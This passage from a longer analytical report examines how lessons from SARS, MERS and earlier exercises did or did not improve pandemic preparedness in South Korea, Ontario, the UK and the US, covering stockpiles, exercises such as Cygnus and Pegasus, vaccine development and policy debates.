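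In Daegu, emergency rooms closed temporarily 40 times after patients with undetected COVID-19 came in. *How to keep patients and staff safe from accidental SARS-CoV-2 exposure* reports 769 hours of closure at six of the city's main emergency rooms between 18 February and 26 March. Hospitals closed their emergency rooms promptly because of how MERS had spread from a crowded one. The lesson was reasonable, but applying it left the city with less emergency care during an epidemic. Hospitals later kept their emergency rooms open by sorting patients more carefully at the entrance and having everyone wear masks.

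South Korea's early success also did not last. In December 2020 a tired public relaxed its precautions over the winter holidays, and daily cases rose above the peaks of the first two waves. By the end of 2023 the country had confirmed 34.6 million cases, about two-thirds of its population, and 30,605 deaths. Most infections came with the Omicron variant from January 2022, when most people had been vaccinated, so the early response probably saved many lives by delaying infections, even though it did not prevent them.

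The government had been too secretive in 2015, and the tracing law that corrected this at first let officials publish too much about patients. It drew objections on privacy grounds, because a timed list of the shops and buses a patient used can identify that person to neighbours or an employer even without a name. Shin and Ki write of "profound ethical tensions" over basic rights, though they discuss them only in general terms. The three experts who sorted the laws for their review had all helped make laws or policy during the two outbreaks, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. During the pandemic, lawmakers limited publication to necessary details, required officials to remove those details once they were no longer needed, and gave patients a way to appeal. They also let local governments, not just the central government, request location data. Shin and Ki think the rules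 on health data still need substantial work.

### SARS in Ontario and the Campbell inquiry

Ontario declared an emergency over SARS in March 2003 and that June set up an independent inquiry, the SARS Commission, under a judge, Archie Campbell. The commission counted 375 probable and suspected cases. Forty-four people died, including two nurses and a doctor. Canadian HR Reporter's *Commission on Ontario’s handling of outbreak found systemic failure* reports that 72% of patients caught the disease in a health-care setting and 45% of those were health workers.

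Protecting staff was therefore one of the inquiry's main concerns. *Spring of Fear*, the SARS Commission's final report, describes a dispute between two groups of specialists who hardly listened to each other. Infection control experts believed SARS spread mostly in large droplets that soon fall to the ground, so a surgical mask was usually enough. Worker safety experts replied that nobody knew enough to rule out spread through the air, and wanted N95 masks for staff at risk. Campbell sided with the worker safety experts, citing the precautionary principle that people should take reasonable steps to reduce a risk without waiting for scientific certainty. He traced this principle to an earlier inquiry into Canada's blood supply.

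The inquiry also found faults in communication, planning, accountability, laboratories and funding, according to Cavalluzzo's *Commission of Inquiry into SARS Issues Final Report*. It described hospitals as dangerous workplaces, like mines and factories, and recommended that they adopt the kind of safety systems Ontario's mines already had.

After SARS, Ontario officials wrote the precautionary principle into the province's pandemic plan, and legislators required the chief medical officer to consider it when issuing orders on protective equipment. The officer did not have to follow it, however, and the old dispute over protective equipment returned with COVID-19. In May 2021 Ontario's public health agency still recommended ordinary precautions against droplets for routine care of COVID-19 patients, and N95 masks only for procedures likely to spray fine particles. However, a directive entitled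 workers to an N95 mask if a health professional judged that they needed one.

Other lessons from SARS were also forgotten. CTV News' *SARS vs. COVID-19* notes that many staff caught SARS after going to help in another unit, and that this happened again early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Canada's federation of nurses' unions (FCSII, 2020) argued that Campbell's recommendations could have averted many of the problems. The unions had a stake in this dispute, but Ontario's auditors, who did not, reached a similar conclusion about equipment.

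### What happened to the masks

Ontario's 2004 pandemic plan advised hospitals, doctors and care homes to keep four weeks' worth of protective equipment, and the province was to store enough for another four. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *COVID-19 Personal Protective Equipment Supply* (2021), the ministry had bought over 60% of its share by March 2007 and nearly all of it by 2009. By 2017 more than 80% of the 26,000 pallets had expired, and the ministry was destroying them without replacing them. The next table shows what was left five days before Ontario confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

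| Item | Target set in 2006/07 | Usable on 22 January 2020 | Expired or too old |
|---|---|---|---|
| N95 masks | 55,000,000 | 0 | 3,509,794 |
| Surgical masks | 94,000,000 | 0 | 6,471,322 |
| Gloves | 42,000,000 | 500 | 4,653,000 |
| Gowns, aprons and coveralls | 25,000,000 | 39,603 | 2,159,453 |
| Face shields and goggles | 13,000,000 | 0 | 320,738 |

Global News reported in March 2020 that a stockpile of about 55 million N95 masks had expired. Most were evidently gone by then, since only 3.5 million were left in January.

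The masks expired because the budget paid for storing them but not for managing them. Nobody tracked the expiry dates or sent masks to hospitals before they expired, although hospitals use masks every day and could have used them up. Storing the expired supplies cost more than $3 million a year. The province's emergency office created a group in 2008 to plan supplies for large emergencies, but it never met. The ministry began a review in 2016 to fix these problems but never completed the plan. In 2019 the province started to centralise all its purchasing, and the health minister later testified that this had delayed restocking.

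The ministry never checked the other half of the scheme, the four weeks of supplies that health-care providers were supposed to keep. In 2013 it raised the recommended amount to 32 weeks for inpatient care but added no checks. Between 5 February and 18 March 2020, providers and others sent 1,674 requests to the nearly empty stockpile. Family doctors and clinics made 1,053 of them. Hospitals made only 44, because they had kept local stocks and had regular suppliers. One care home asked for help on 5 March, saying that its supplier had sent nothing for two months, and received equipment a month later. The delay was partly because the home had not said what it needed.

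By the end of 2020, Ontario had obtained about 29.5 million N95 masks from all sources, little more than half of the 55 million it was supposed to have in its stockpile at the start of the pandemic. Hospitals would have used more masks if they had been available, but a full, working stockpile could still have covered most of the first year.

The province then made the opposite mistake and bought too many masks. Between October 2020 and April 2021 it signed contracts to buy 188 million surgical masks a year. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Supply Ontario* (2025), the provincial purchasing agency created in 2020 distributed only 39 million in 2024/25, partly because many hospitals and other providers had switched to more protective masks. CP24 (2025) reports that Ontario has written off $1.4 billion of equipment and that the agency still has no effective system for tracking its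 stock. Auditors had already found in 2017 that nobody was tracking the stock, so Ontario knew about the fault for years without fixing it.

### Why South Korea kept more of what it learned

South Korea made laws while Ontario gave advice, but this explains only part of the difference between them. Ontario only recommended that providers hold stocks of their own. The provincial stockpile, however, was the ministry's responsibility, and it needed a budget more than a law. Ontario did write the precautionary principle into law, but doing so did not supply any masks.

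The time between outbreaks matters at least as much. South Korea had less than five years and Ontario had almost seventeen. Ontario's stockpile was nearly full six years after SARS, so if COVID-19 had arrived in 2009, its preparations would probably look successful. The ministry treated undated equipment as too old after five years, so the whole stock would have needed replacing about twice before 2020. Nobody knows how well South Korea's system would have worked after seventeen years.

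South Korea and Ontario also had different kinds of things to maintain. A rule on emergency approval costs almost nothing to keep and does not expire. Where South Korea needed expensive buildings, it was also behind, even after five years. It maintained its testing system better because the disease agency owned the system and had reasons to use it, for Zika in 2016 and in the 2019 exercise. In Ontario, the ministry's emergency centre owned the masks but had no money to manage them. It kept them as a last resort, so no doctor or nurse would have noticed that they were going out of date. Regular use prevents this problem in the Bangladeshi cyclone shelters that double as schools, as it did in the Ontario hospitals that bought masks all the time.

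### Whether earlier outbreaks predict better results

Two places are too few to show that experience generally helps, so researchers have compared many countries. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries*, used weekly data for 2020 from up to 99 countries. For each week, they estimated how cases and deaths varied with about 20 national characteristics, including SARS cases in 2002 and 2003, and they averaged the weekly results. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much countries typically differ) in SARS cases was associated with roughly 27% to 30% fewer COVID-19 cases and 29% to 39% fewer deaths, depending on the model. Of the characteristics studied, SARS cases explained the third-largest share of the variation in COVID-19 cases.

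That is a large effect, but at least three-quarters of the countries had no SARS cases, so the estimate depends on the few that did. Many of those are neighbours in East and South-East Asia and have other things in common. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* also found fewer deaths in countries that had had SARS, and found that mortality in 2020 was 114 times higher in its Western countries than in its Eastern ones. SARS can explain at most a small part of that gap, since the populations also differed in other ways. The Western ones were older and more often obese, for example.

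Geography and border policy could also explain some of the apparent benefit. Islands can control arrivals more easily, and so can South Korea, whose only land border is closed. New Zealand had hardly any SARS and recorded 25 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. Chang and colleagues allowed for tourist numbers but not for islands or border closures, and they describe their results as correlations. *Association of Country-wide Coronavirus Mortality with Demographics, Testing, Lockdowns*, which covered 196 countries up to May 2020, linked looser travel restrictions to more deaths and longer use of masks by the public to fewer. It found no link between deaths and the amount of testing, which does not fit the usual account of South Korea's success. But countries with bad outbreaks also had more reason to test, which could hide a benefit of testing.

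Strict border controls do not explain South Korea's early results well. In February 2020 the country barred foreigners coming from Hubei, the Chinese province where the epidemic began, but rejected calls to ban all arrivals from China. Mask-wearing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Koreans already wore masks against air pollution, and MERS may have made them more willing to do so. If an earlier outbreak leads people to wear masks, masks are part of how experience helps, and a study that adjusts for them will understate the benefit of that experience.

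Experience may also help by making people react sooner. Chang and colleagues cite Ru and others, who used internet searches and government policies to show that countries with SARS experience responded earlier. This finding fits South Korea better than Ontario, where the ministry was phoning suppliers by 23 January 2020 but had no masks to send out.

*Why were some countries more successful than others* looked for combinations of conditions associated with few or many years of life lost early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Some countries with experience of epidemics did badly, and some without it did well when other conditions were favourable. Researchers have even less to compare for MERS, because only Saudi Arabia had more cases than South Korea. Saudi Arabia set up a command centre, a disease agency and a national laboratory after its outbreaks, according to *Cancer care during the COVID-19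 pandemic*. By 1 June 2020 it had 525 deaths among about 87,000 COVID-19 cases. That share is low, but it might have been much the same without the new institutions because the country's population is young.

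## British pandemic exercises before and after COVID-19

The United Kingdom had only one confirmed case of SARS, so its officials, unlike those in Ontario and South Korea, had no large outbreak at home to learn from. They relied mostly on exercises. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19, describes 14 of the main exercises held between 2003 and 2018. The table lists nine of them and one problem that came up in each.

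| Exercise | Date | Simulated disease and area | A problem that came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipshape | June 2003 | SARS, England and Wales | No strategy for care homes |
| Goliath | December 2003 | SARS, Northern Ireland | Contact tracing needed a way to scale up |
| Bennachie | December 2004 | SARS, Scotland | Too little protective equipment |
| Winter Willow | January–February 2007 | Influenza, whole UK | A surge in demand for masks and antibiotics |
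| Cygnus (Wales) | October 2014 | Influenza, Wales | Doubts about private care homes' plans |
| Alice | February 2016 | MERS, England | No clear choice between quarantine and self-isolation |
| Silver Swan | April 2016 | Influenza, Scotland | Difficulty testing whether masks fitted staff |
| Cygnus | October 2016 | Influenza, whole UK | Too little capacity for a severe pandemic |
| Iris | March 2018 | MERS, Scotland | Availability of protective equipment |

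British officials could also learn from a real event, the swine flu pandemic of 2009. An official review the next year called the response "proportionate and effective", but warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner. Hallett thinks the mild pandemic gave the government a false sense of security, much as a near miss can. In 2016, participants in Cygnus still relied on their memories of 2009 instead of consulting the written plans.

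### Alice and Cygnus

In February 2016, nine months after MERS broke out in South Korea, the Department of Health held a tabletop exercise called Alice. England's chief medical officer had been worried about whether the country could handle a large MERS outbreak. In the scenario, three people go into hospital with the disease, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts.

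The participants asked how South Korea had managed to quarantine so many people. They discussed putting people up in hotels and whether the law allowed anyone to restrict their movements, but thought it might be more practical to ask them to stay at home, with daily contact from a specialist. They agreed on 12 actions. Officials were to develop a MERS testing procedure and a plan to scale it up, write a briefing paper on South Korea, and compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation.

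The department was supposed to assign each action to someone, but never did. Christopher Wormald, its most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that officials had partly carried out some of the actions. Nobody finished the quarantine plan or the paper on South Korea. In September 2020 the department concluded that knowing more about Asian countries' responses "might have enabled us to start to build testing systems earlier".

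Cygnus was much bigger, with more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency planning groups and six prisons taking part over three days in October 2016. Its scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) lists 22 lessons, and its main conclusion is that Britain's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

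Public Health England suggested that the "appropriate organisations" review the lessons and decide whether to do anything more. For some lessons it named a leader, such as NHS England, which runs England's health service. But it told "all organisations" to examine the problem of staff absence, and it could hardly have checked whether they did.

Because Cygnus began in week seven of its imagined pandemic, participants did not have to try to stop the virus from spreading. This fitted the government's 2011 influenza strategy, which, in Hallett's view, aimed mainly to manage a pandemic's casualties rather than prevent them. No exercise in any of the four nations practised mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Alice included the question of how to stop transmission, but only for an outbreak of 50 cases, and nobody considered the two exercises together to ask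 how Britain might contain a new disease that spread as fast as influenza.

### Three recommendations and their state in January 2020

Expanding contact tracing and testing was one of the oldest recommendations. In 2005, after SARS, the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled large outbreaks elsewhere, even without a rapid test or a vaccine. It also warned that Britain would need many more staff to follow up large numbers of contacts.

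After the Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, officials built a system for small numbers of patients. Local health teams would trace the contacts of each Ebola patient, and four new centres in England would normally provide a total of eight beds for patients with dangerous airborne diseases. Duncan Selbie, the chief executive of Public Health England, later told the inquiry that when the agency spoke of "large scale" outbreaks of such diseases, it meant a few hundred cases. In January 2017 the agency told a group of government modellers that laboratories might run short of capacity in a pandemic. It was confident that it had done everything it could about this, and thought it was unlikely to use private laboratories. In January 2020 none of the four UK nations had a testing and tracing system that it could scale up.

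Planning for social care made little more progress. Participants in Shipshape had asked for a care homes strategy in 2003. By the time of Cygnus, hospitals planned to free beds in a pandemic by moving patients into social care, which would then need a lot of support. A government board set up after Cygnus added adult social care to its work plan in April 2017. By January 2020, the board had not finished planning for extra capacity in health and social care, and private care home companies could not help because they did not know the findings from Cygnus.

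Protective equipment is a more favourable case. Britain had a stockpile in 2020 and did better than Ontario. Wormald said that the country as a whole never ran out, although some places ran short and staff there had to use the wrong equipment. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said it was hard to get supplies out of storage quickly. Close-fitting masks also protect people properly only if somebody has checked that they fit. Participants in Silver Swan raised this problem repeatedly in April 2016, but Scotland still had not dealt with it when the pandemic began.

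According to a government analysis published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), as of June 2020 officials had fully addressed eight of the 22 Cygnus lessons, partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. However, this count gives a finished document the same weight as a working service.

### Why the work stopped

Senior ministers knew about Cygnus. In February 2017 the prime minister, Theresa May, told the cabinet subcommittee on emergencies that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The subcommittee agreed that officials should consider asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures" against transmission. But according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus.

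In March the government set up the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, and the board left all three of these ideas out of its plan. It was supposed to finish by early 2018, but in April 2018 ministers wrote that there was more to do and promised an update in early 2019. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Hancock told the inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it seemed that someone was dealing with the matter.

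Hallett gives several reasons for the inaction. Officials were short of staff and money. They wrote long plans and guidance when they needed laboratories and trained people, and nobody was clearly accountable for the result. Ministers and officials changed jobs often, so the government forgot what it had learned. Hallett also thinks secrecy may have contributed, because outsiders could not press for changes they had never heard of.

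Former ministers and officials mainly blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. By January 2019 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning office, had paused everything except those preparations and a few essential activities. For that whole year, Northern Ireland stopped planning for extra health and social care capacity. Moving staff was not unreasonable in itself, since the government knew when a no-deal exit might happen but couldn't know when a pandemic would.

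Two ministers, Oliver Dowden and Michael Gove, went further and argued that Yellowhammer had helped. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra people who could move to the pandemic response, and Dowden said the country was "match fit". The inquiry also heard that officials had learned more about essential supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines. This seems a real example of transfer, since a hospital needs the same medicines whether a border delay or a pandemic interrupts supply. But this work would have done little for testing or care homes, which were the parts of pandemic planning that had stopped.

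The timing also makes Yellowhammer a weak excuse for the delays. In February 2016, four months before the referendum on leaving the European Union, nobody was responsible for the actions from Alice. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources to the influenza programme. The board had already missed its first deadline when the no-deal preparations expanded in late 2018, and Hallett concluded that it would have finished late even without them. The Cabinet Office had also shifted its priorities for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. Yellowhammer was an extreme case of a disruption that occurred about three times a year, so a pandemic programme without staff protected from reassignment was always likely to stall.

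Still, the board finished a draft pandemic influenza bill, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and made some progress on plans for handling a large number of deaths. The bill probably saved officials a good deal of drafting in the first weeks of the pandemic. It was also one of the easiest items on the board's list, because lawyers could write it without buying anything or hiring anyone and, like South Korea's rule on emergency test approval, it needed little upkeep.

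Hallett concluded that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had held better exercises and carried out their recommendations. That is probably true of social care but less obvious for testing, because even a government that had implemented all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have prepared mainly to treat the sick and bury the dead. The paper on South Korea might have been more valuable, but in early 2016 South Korea had not yet used its new rule to bring private laboratories into testing, so the authors would have had to recognise the rule's importance without seeing it work. Someone would then have had to pay for British laboratories to copy it. The department's admission suggests that an earlier start was possible, but nobody has estimated how many lives it would have saved.

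### Exercise Pegasus and the 2026 strategy

Hallett recommended that the four governments hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years. Winter Willow and Cygnus, the two UK-wide exercises on Hallett's list, were more than nine years apart, and almost nine more years passed before the next one. Hallett also recommended that the governments publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevented it, and keep these documents in a single archive for everyone involved in emergencies. A "red team" of outside experts would challenge the design of each exercise.

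Exercise Pegasus took place in the autumn of 2025. Before it began, a minister called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in British history (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local emergency planners. The main days covered the emergence of a disease (18 September), attempts to contain it (9 October) and efforts to limit the harm once it had spread (30 October). The scenario used a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The government said the lessons would apply to a range of diseases (UK Parliament website).

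Pegasus clearly improved on Cygnus in two respects. It covered the early stages, when officials might still stop an outbreak, and it did not simulate influenza, so participants could rely less on plans and memories from 2009. The organisers also seem to have involved more of the people whom earlier exercises had neglected. Two experts on health inequality examined documents from 12 exercises between 2007 and 2018 for Hallett's inquiry and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people. VODG's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) confirms that Pegasus included at least one group of disability charities.

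The government has been slower to publish the results. Live participation ended on 5 November 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025), so under Hallett's timetable the report would have been due by early February 2026 and the action plan by early May. When a member of Parliament asked about the report, the health minister Ashley Dalton replied that a single document would cover all four phases, including a final recovery phase that was still to come (Parallel Parliament). In January 2026 the government whip Baroness Anderson told the House of Lords that the recovery phase was planned for the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). There seems to be no public confirmation that it took place.

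The full report is due in winter 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, and had not appeared by early December. Waiting for the recovery phase justifies some of the delay, but if that phase ended by August as planned, the three months have passed even when counted from its end. Public Health England dated its final report on Cygnus less than nine months after the exercise. Thirteen months after the main part of Pegasus, outsiders still do not know most of its findings.

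The government used some early findings in its pandemic strategy, published on 25 March 2026, within five months of the live exercise. The strategy replaces the 2011 influenza strategy and sets out goals to meet by 2030, according to ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026). HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* reports that about £1 billion of investment supports it. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* lists measures including better surveillance, better access to vaccines and treatments, and a greater ability to offer testing to the whole population. Expanding testing would address a weakness that British officials had known about for more than twenty years.

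Hallett had criticised the government's general plan for emergencies, published in 2022, partly because its timetable ran to 2030 and it came with no new money. The new strategy also runs to 2030, but it has funding. It is untested, because Exercise Pegasus preceded it. Before the exercise, Marsh told NHS England's board in *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* that work on a new pandemic response plan was still under way. Using an exercise to write a plan makes sense, as Louisiana's officials found with Hurricane Pam, but the resulting plan still needs testing.

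### What publication and a fixed interval add

When exercise reports are published, the people who would have to carry out a plan can check it. In England the Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not obtain the Cygnus report until 2020, after another body had gone to court. It first heard of Alice in the autumn of 2022. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, told Hallett's inquiry that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed how councils planned. Only eight of the 42 local emergency planning groups had taken part in Cygnus, so the others could learn from it only through a report.

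But publishing the findings would not have been enough, because the ministers and officials who could have acted on Cygnus already had them. The action plan is probably the more useful half of Hallett's recommendation. If the Department of Health had been required in 2016 to publish who was responsible for each action from Alice, it would have had to assign someone to each one or admit that it had not. Hancock could also have compared the board's promises with its results, and would have had less reason to feel reassured just because the board existed.

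Some of this monitoring now exists. The Cabinet Office's page *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), last updated in late November 2026, links to a public dashboard on how the government is carrying out the recommendations. The Scottish Government (2026) lists what it promised to do about each recommendation beside what it has done since. These are the governments' own accounts of their progress, so they are less reliable than an outside audit like the one that found Ontario's expired masks.

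Publication could also lead officials to choose easier scenarios or describe faults more gently, because they would expect newspapers to report their failures. However, Hallett found that officials used jargon and euphemism to disguise unfinished work even when hardly anyone outside government could read the reports, so secrecy had not made them especially frank. Pegasus will be the first real test of the effect of publication. Given the size of the exercise, a report with few specific criticisms would be a bad sign.

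A fixed interval makes an exercise harder to put off when another emergency comes up, and sets a date by which people can expect to see progress. But Britain held plenty of exercises before 2020, including three of the nine in the table in 2016 alone, and they repeatedly revealed the same faults. A regular exercise adds most to testability if it starts by checking whether anyone has fixed the faults from the last one. Hallett does not ask for this in her recommendation on exercises, although in another she asks each government to report to its legislature at least every three years on what it has done about earlier recommendations.

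On a three-year cycle, the next UK-wide exercise is due by the autumn of 2028, two years before the strategy's end date. The capacity for mass testing would be worth checking. In a discussion or a command post exercise, participants could accept a laboratory manager's word that the capacity existed, as participants in Hurricane Pam accepted FEMA's assurances. Asking the laboratories to process a day's worth of samples at the planned rate would cost more and disrupt their ordinary work, but it would show whether they had the staff, supplies and transport.

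## COVID-19 as preparation for the next pandemic

Exercises such as Pegasus leave out the public, but almost everybody on earth took part in the response to COVID-19. The disease killed about seven million people by the official count and 28 million by estimates of excess mortality, according to *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens* (Cullinan, 2026). If experience alone made the next response better, the world would now be far better prepared than it was in 2019.

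In February 2026, WHO answered "yes and no" to the question of whether the world was better prepared for the next pandemic. Three months later, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), by the independent Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, concluded that the world is not safer, because the risk of pandemics has grown faster than investment against them. The two conclusions are compatible, since a country can be better prepared and still be in more danger if outbreaks become more frequent.

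In the United States, COVID-19 broadly improved the science of preparedness but worsened attitudes. Scientists can probably produce a vaccine against a new influenza virus or coronavirus faster than they could have in 2019. But the United States, which paid for much of that progress, now has fewer people to contain an outbreak before a vaccine exists, and many of its health officials have weaker legal powers.

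### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

Vaccine developers usually work one step at a time. They test a candidate on a few dozen people for safety, then on hundreds to find the dose, then on tens of thousands to see whether it prevents disease. They put off large-scale production until they know it works. This keeps a company from paying to mass-produce a vaccine that fails, but the whole process takes years. Before COVID-19, the fastest vaccine to be developed, against mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

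Operation Warp Speed, which the American health and defence departments launched in May 2020, moved much of the financial risk to the government. Companies saved time mostly by waiting less. They overlapped the stages of testing and made doses while the final trials were still running, though they would have had to throw away the doses of any vaccine that failed. In July the government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses, provided that regulators authorised the vaccine. The final trials were full size, with about 30,000 volunteers for Moderna's vaccine and 44,000 for Pfizer's.

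The US government backed six main vaccine candidates using three different technologies. If each had had an even chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one would work would have been 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. The real chances were not independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same protein on the virus's surface and might all have failed if that was the wrong target. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccine eleven months later.

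It is hard to say how much of this was due to the programme. Pfizer took no federal money for development and still finished first, so the programme probably did more to increase the supply of doses than to speed up invention. Researchers who had worked on MERS already knew how to hold the surface protein in the right shape. Both leading vaccines used mRNA, genetic instructions from which the body's cells make a harmless piece of the virus, and scientists had been developing that technology for decades. The trials also finished quickly because COVID-19 was widespread that autumn. A trial cannot finish until enough volunteers fall ill, so a vaccine against a rarer disease would take longer to test however much the government spent.

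The weakest part of the US vaccine effort was getting the vaccine into people. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December 2020 but reached about three million. They had planned in great detail how to make and ship the vaccine, but left most of the vaccinating to state and local health departments, which had little money for the job.

### What large trials taught about treatment

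In March 2020 researchers at Oxford began RECOVERY, a trial that ran in most of Britain's acute hospitals. They kept the paperwork short enough that a doctor could enter a patient in minutes, and a computer then assigned the treatment at random. In June, less than 100 days after the first patient joined, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. Patients who needed no oxygen did not benefit and may have done slightly worse. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors had prescribed widely, did not help.

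American hospitals treated more patients but spread them over many trials, most of them too small to detect a benefit of this size. A country therefore needs a common trial ready before the patients arrive.

Some practices from COVID-19 trials have carried over. Congo now has an Ebola epidemic, and WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026) reports that experts recommended adding two vaccines to a trial already under way, much as the RECOVERY trial had added drugs for COVID-19. This approach is not entirely due to COVID-19, because researchers in Congo had already compared several Ebola treatments in one trial in 2018.

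### What remains in dispute about lockdowns and schools

Estimates of the effect of lockdowns differ enormously. Researchers at Imperial College London calculated in 2020 that restrictions had saved about three million lives in 11 European countries by early May. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke reviewed the research in 2022 and concluded that lockdowns had reduced deaths in spring 2020 by 0.2%, an estimate they later raised to about 3%.

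Much of the gap comes from different counterfactuals. The Imperial model compared what happened with an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour. The economists mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones, so they did not count the precautions that people took anyway as an effect of lockdown. Using phone data, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson showed that visits to American businesses fell by 60% in the spring of 2020, and that legal orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the fall. But people might have stayed at home less if officials had sounded less alarmed, so the orders and the fear are not fully separate causes.

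Researchers have measured the harms of school closures much better than the benefits. Between 2019 and 2022, average mathematics scores in the American national test fell by 8 points for eighth-graders (aged about 13), and several studies found larger losses where schools stayed closed longer. Nobody has a comparable figure for infections prevented, because most places closed schools in the same weeks as everything else. Supporters and opponents of closures both cite Sweden, which kept schools open for children under 16. Its death rate in 2020 was well above those of its Nordic neighbours, but its excess mortality over the whole pandemic was among the lowest in Europe.

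Lockdowns also harmed some people more than others, and a measure that is tolerable in Finland may be unworkable in Mozambique. According to Cullinan, the PRIME Commission, an international research project with 20 country studies, found that people who lived from day to day in Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mozambique, Tanzania and Lebanon went hungry within days of a lockdown.

Doctors learned how dexamethasone affects COVID-19 patients by giving it to some at random and not to others. Hardly any government randomized which schools or shops reopened first, although staggered reopening in 2020 and 2021 offered many chances to do so. Officials writing pandemic plans today therefore know which steroid to order, but they do not know whether to close primary schools and are likely to base that decision on politics or memory.

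### The state of mRNA vaccines

A manufacturer can adapt an mRNA vaccine to a new virus mostly by changing the instructions the vaccine carries. The standard way to make influenza vaccine is still to grow the virus in hens' eggs, as in 1976. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist who directs the research centre CIDRAP, said that factories using eggs would need 14 months to make pandemic vaccine for about two billion people, while mRNA factories could supply all eight billion within a year.

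In 2025 the American government stopped paying for much of this work. pharmaphorum's *Moderna's $760m-plus flu vaccine contracts are nixed by HHS* reports that Moderna had won $176 million in 2024 for a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu and $590 million more in January 2025 for pandemic influenza vaccines. The health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cancelled the programme despite positive clinical results. That August the department ended 22 mRNA projects worth about $500 million, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov’t Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development*. The department argued that mRNA vaccines do not protect well against infections of the upper airways. This is partly true of mild infections some months after vaccination, but the vaccines prevented severe disease well, which matters more in a pandemic.

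Companies are unlikely to replace the lost US funding because nobody buys a bird flu vaccine until there is a pandemic, an expert explained in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. Other countries and international funders are still paying for research, but Americans might then have to wait for vaccine made abroad.

mRNA vaccine technology has survived. The FDA refused in February 2026 to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu, but its advisers backed the vaccine unanimously in June (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*). In August it became the first mRNA flu vaccine approved in the United States, for people aged 50 and over. In the final trial, its relative efficacy was 26.6%, or about a quarter fewer cases than with a standard vaccine (Pecci, 2026, *FDA nod is just the first hurdle for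 Moderna’s potential blockbuster*). If people buy the vaccine every winter, this may improve preparedness for the next pandemic by keeping the factory running and its staff in practice.

### Sewage, masks and staff

In September 2020 the CDC set up a national system for detecting viruses in sewage. Infected people shed virus whether or not they see a doctor, so the system can detect an outbreak that clinics miss, and laboratories can add tests for other diseases at little cost. It grew to more than a thousand sites. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. A cut that large would mainly reduce the number of places sampled, which would make a new virus easier to miss.

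The US national stockpile of N95 masks was nearly empty in early 2020. By January 2022 it held more than 750 million, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public. The masks typically last about five years, so those bought in 2021 are now reaching their expiry dates. Ontario bought masks after SARS and let them expire.

Staff cuts have been much more visible. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, eliminating about 2,400 posts at the CDC, although it later took some people back. The government also dissolved USAID, the agency that had led its response to epidemics abroad. When people who have run an epidemic response leave, the government loses their experience, which is harder to replace with money than a sewage laboratory.

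### Slow progress on international arrangements

In 2021 the leaders of the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, a plan to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. COVID-19 vaccines took more than three times as long. The plan depends on doing much of the research beforehand, by studying families of viruses rather than single ones.

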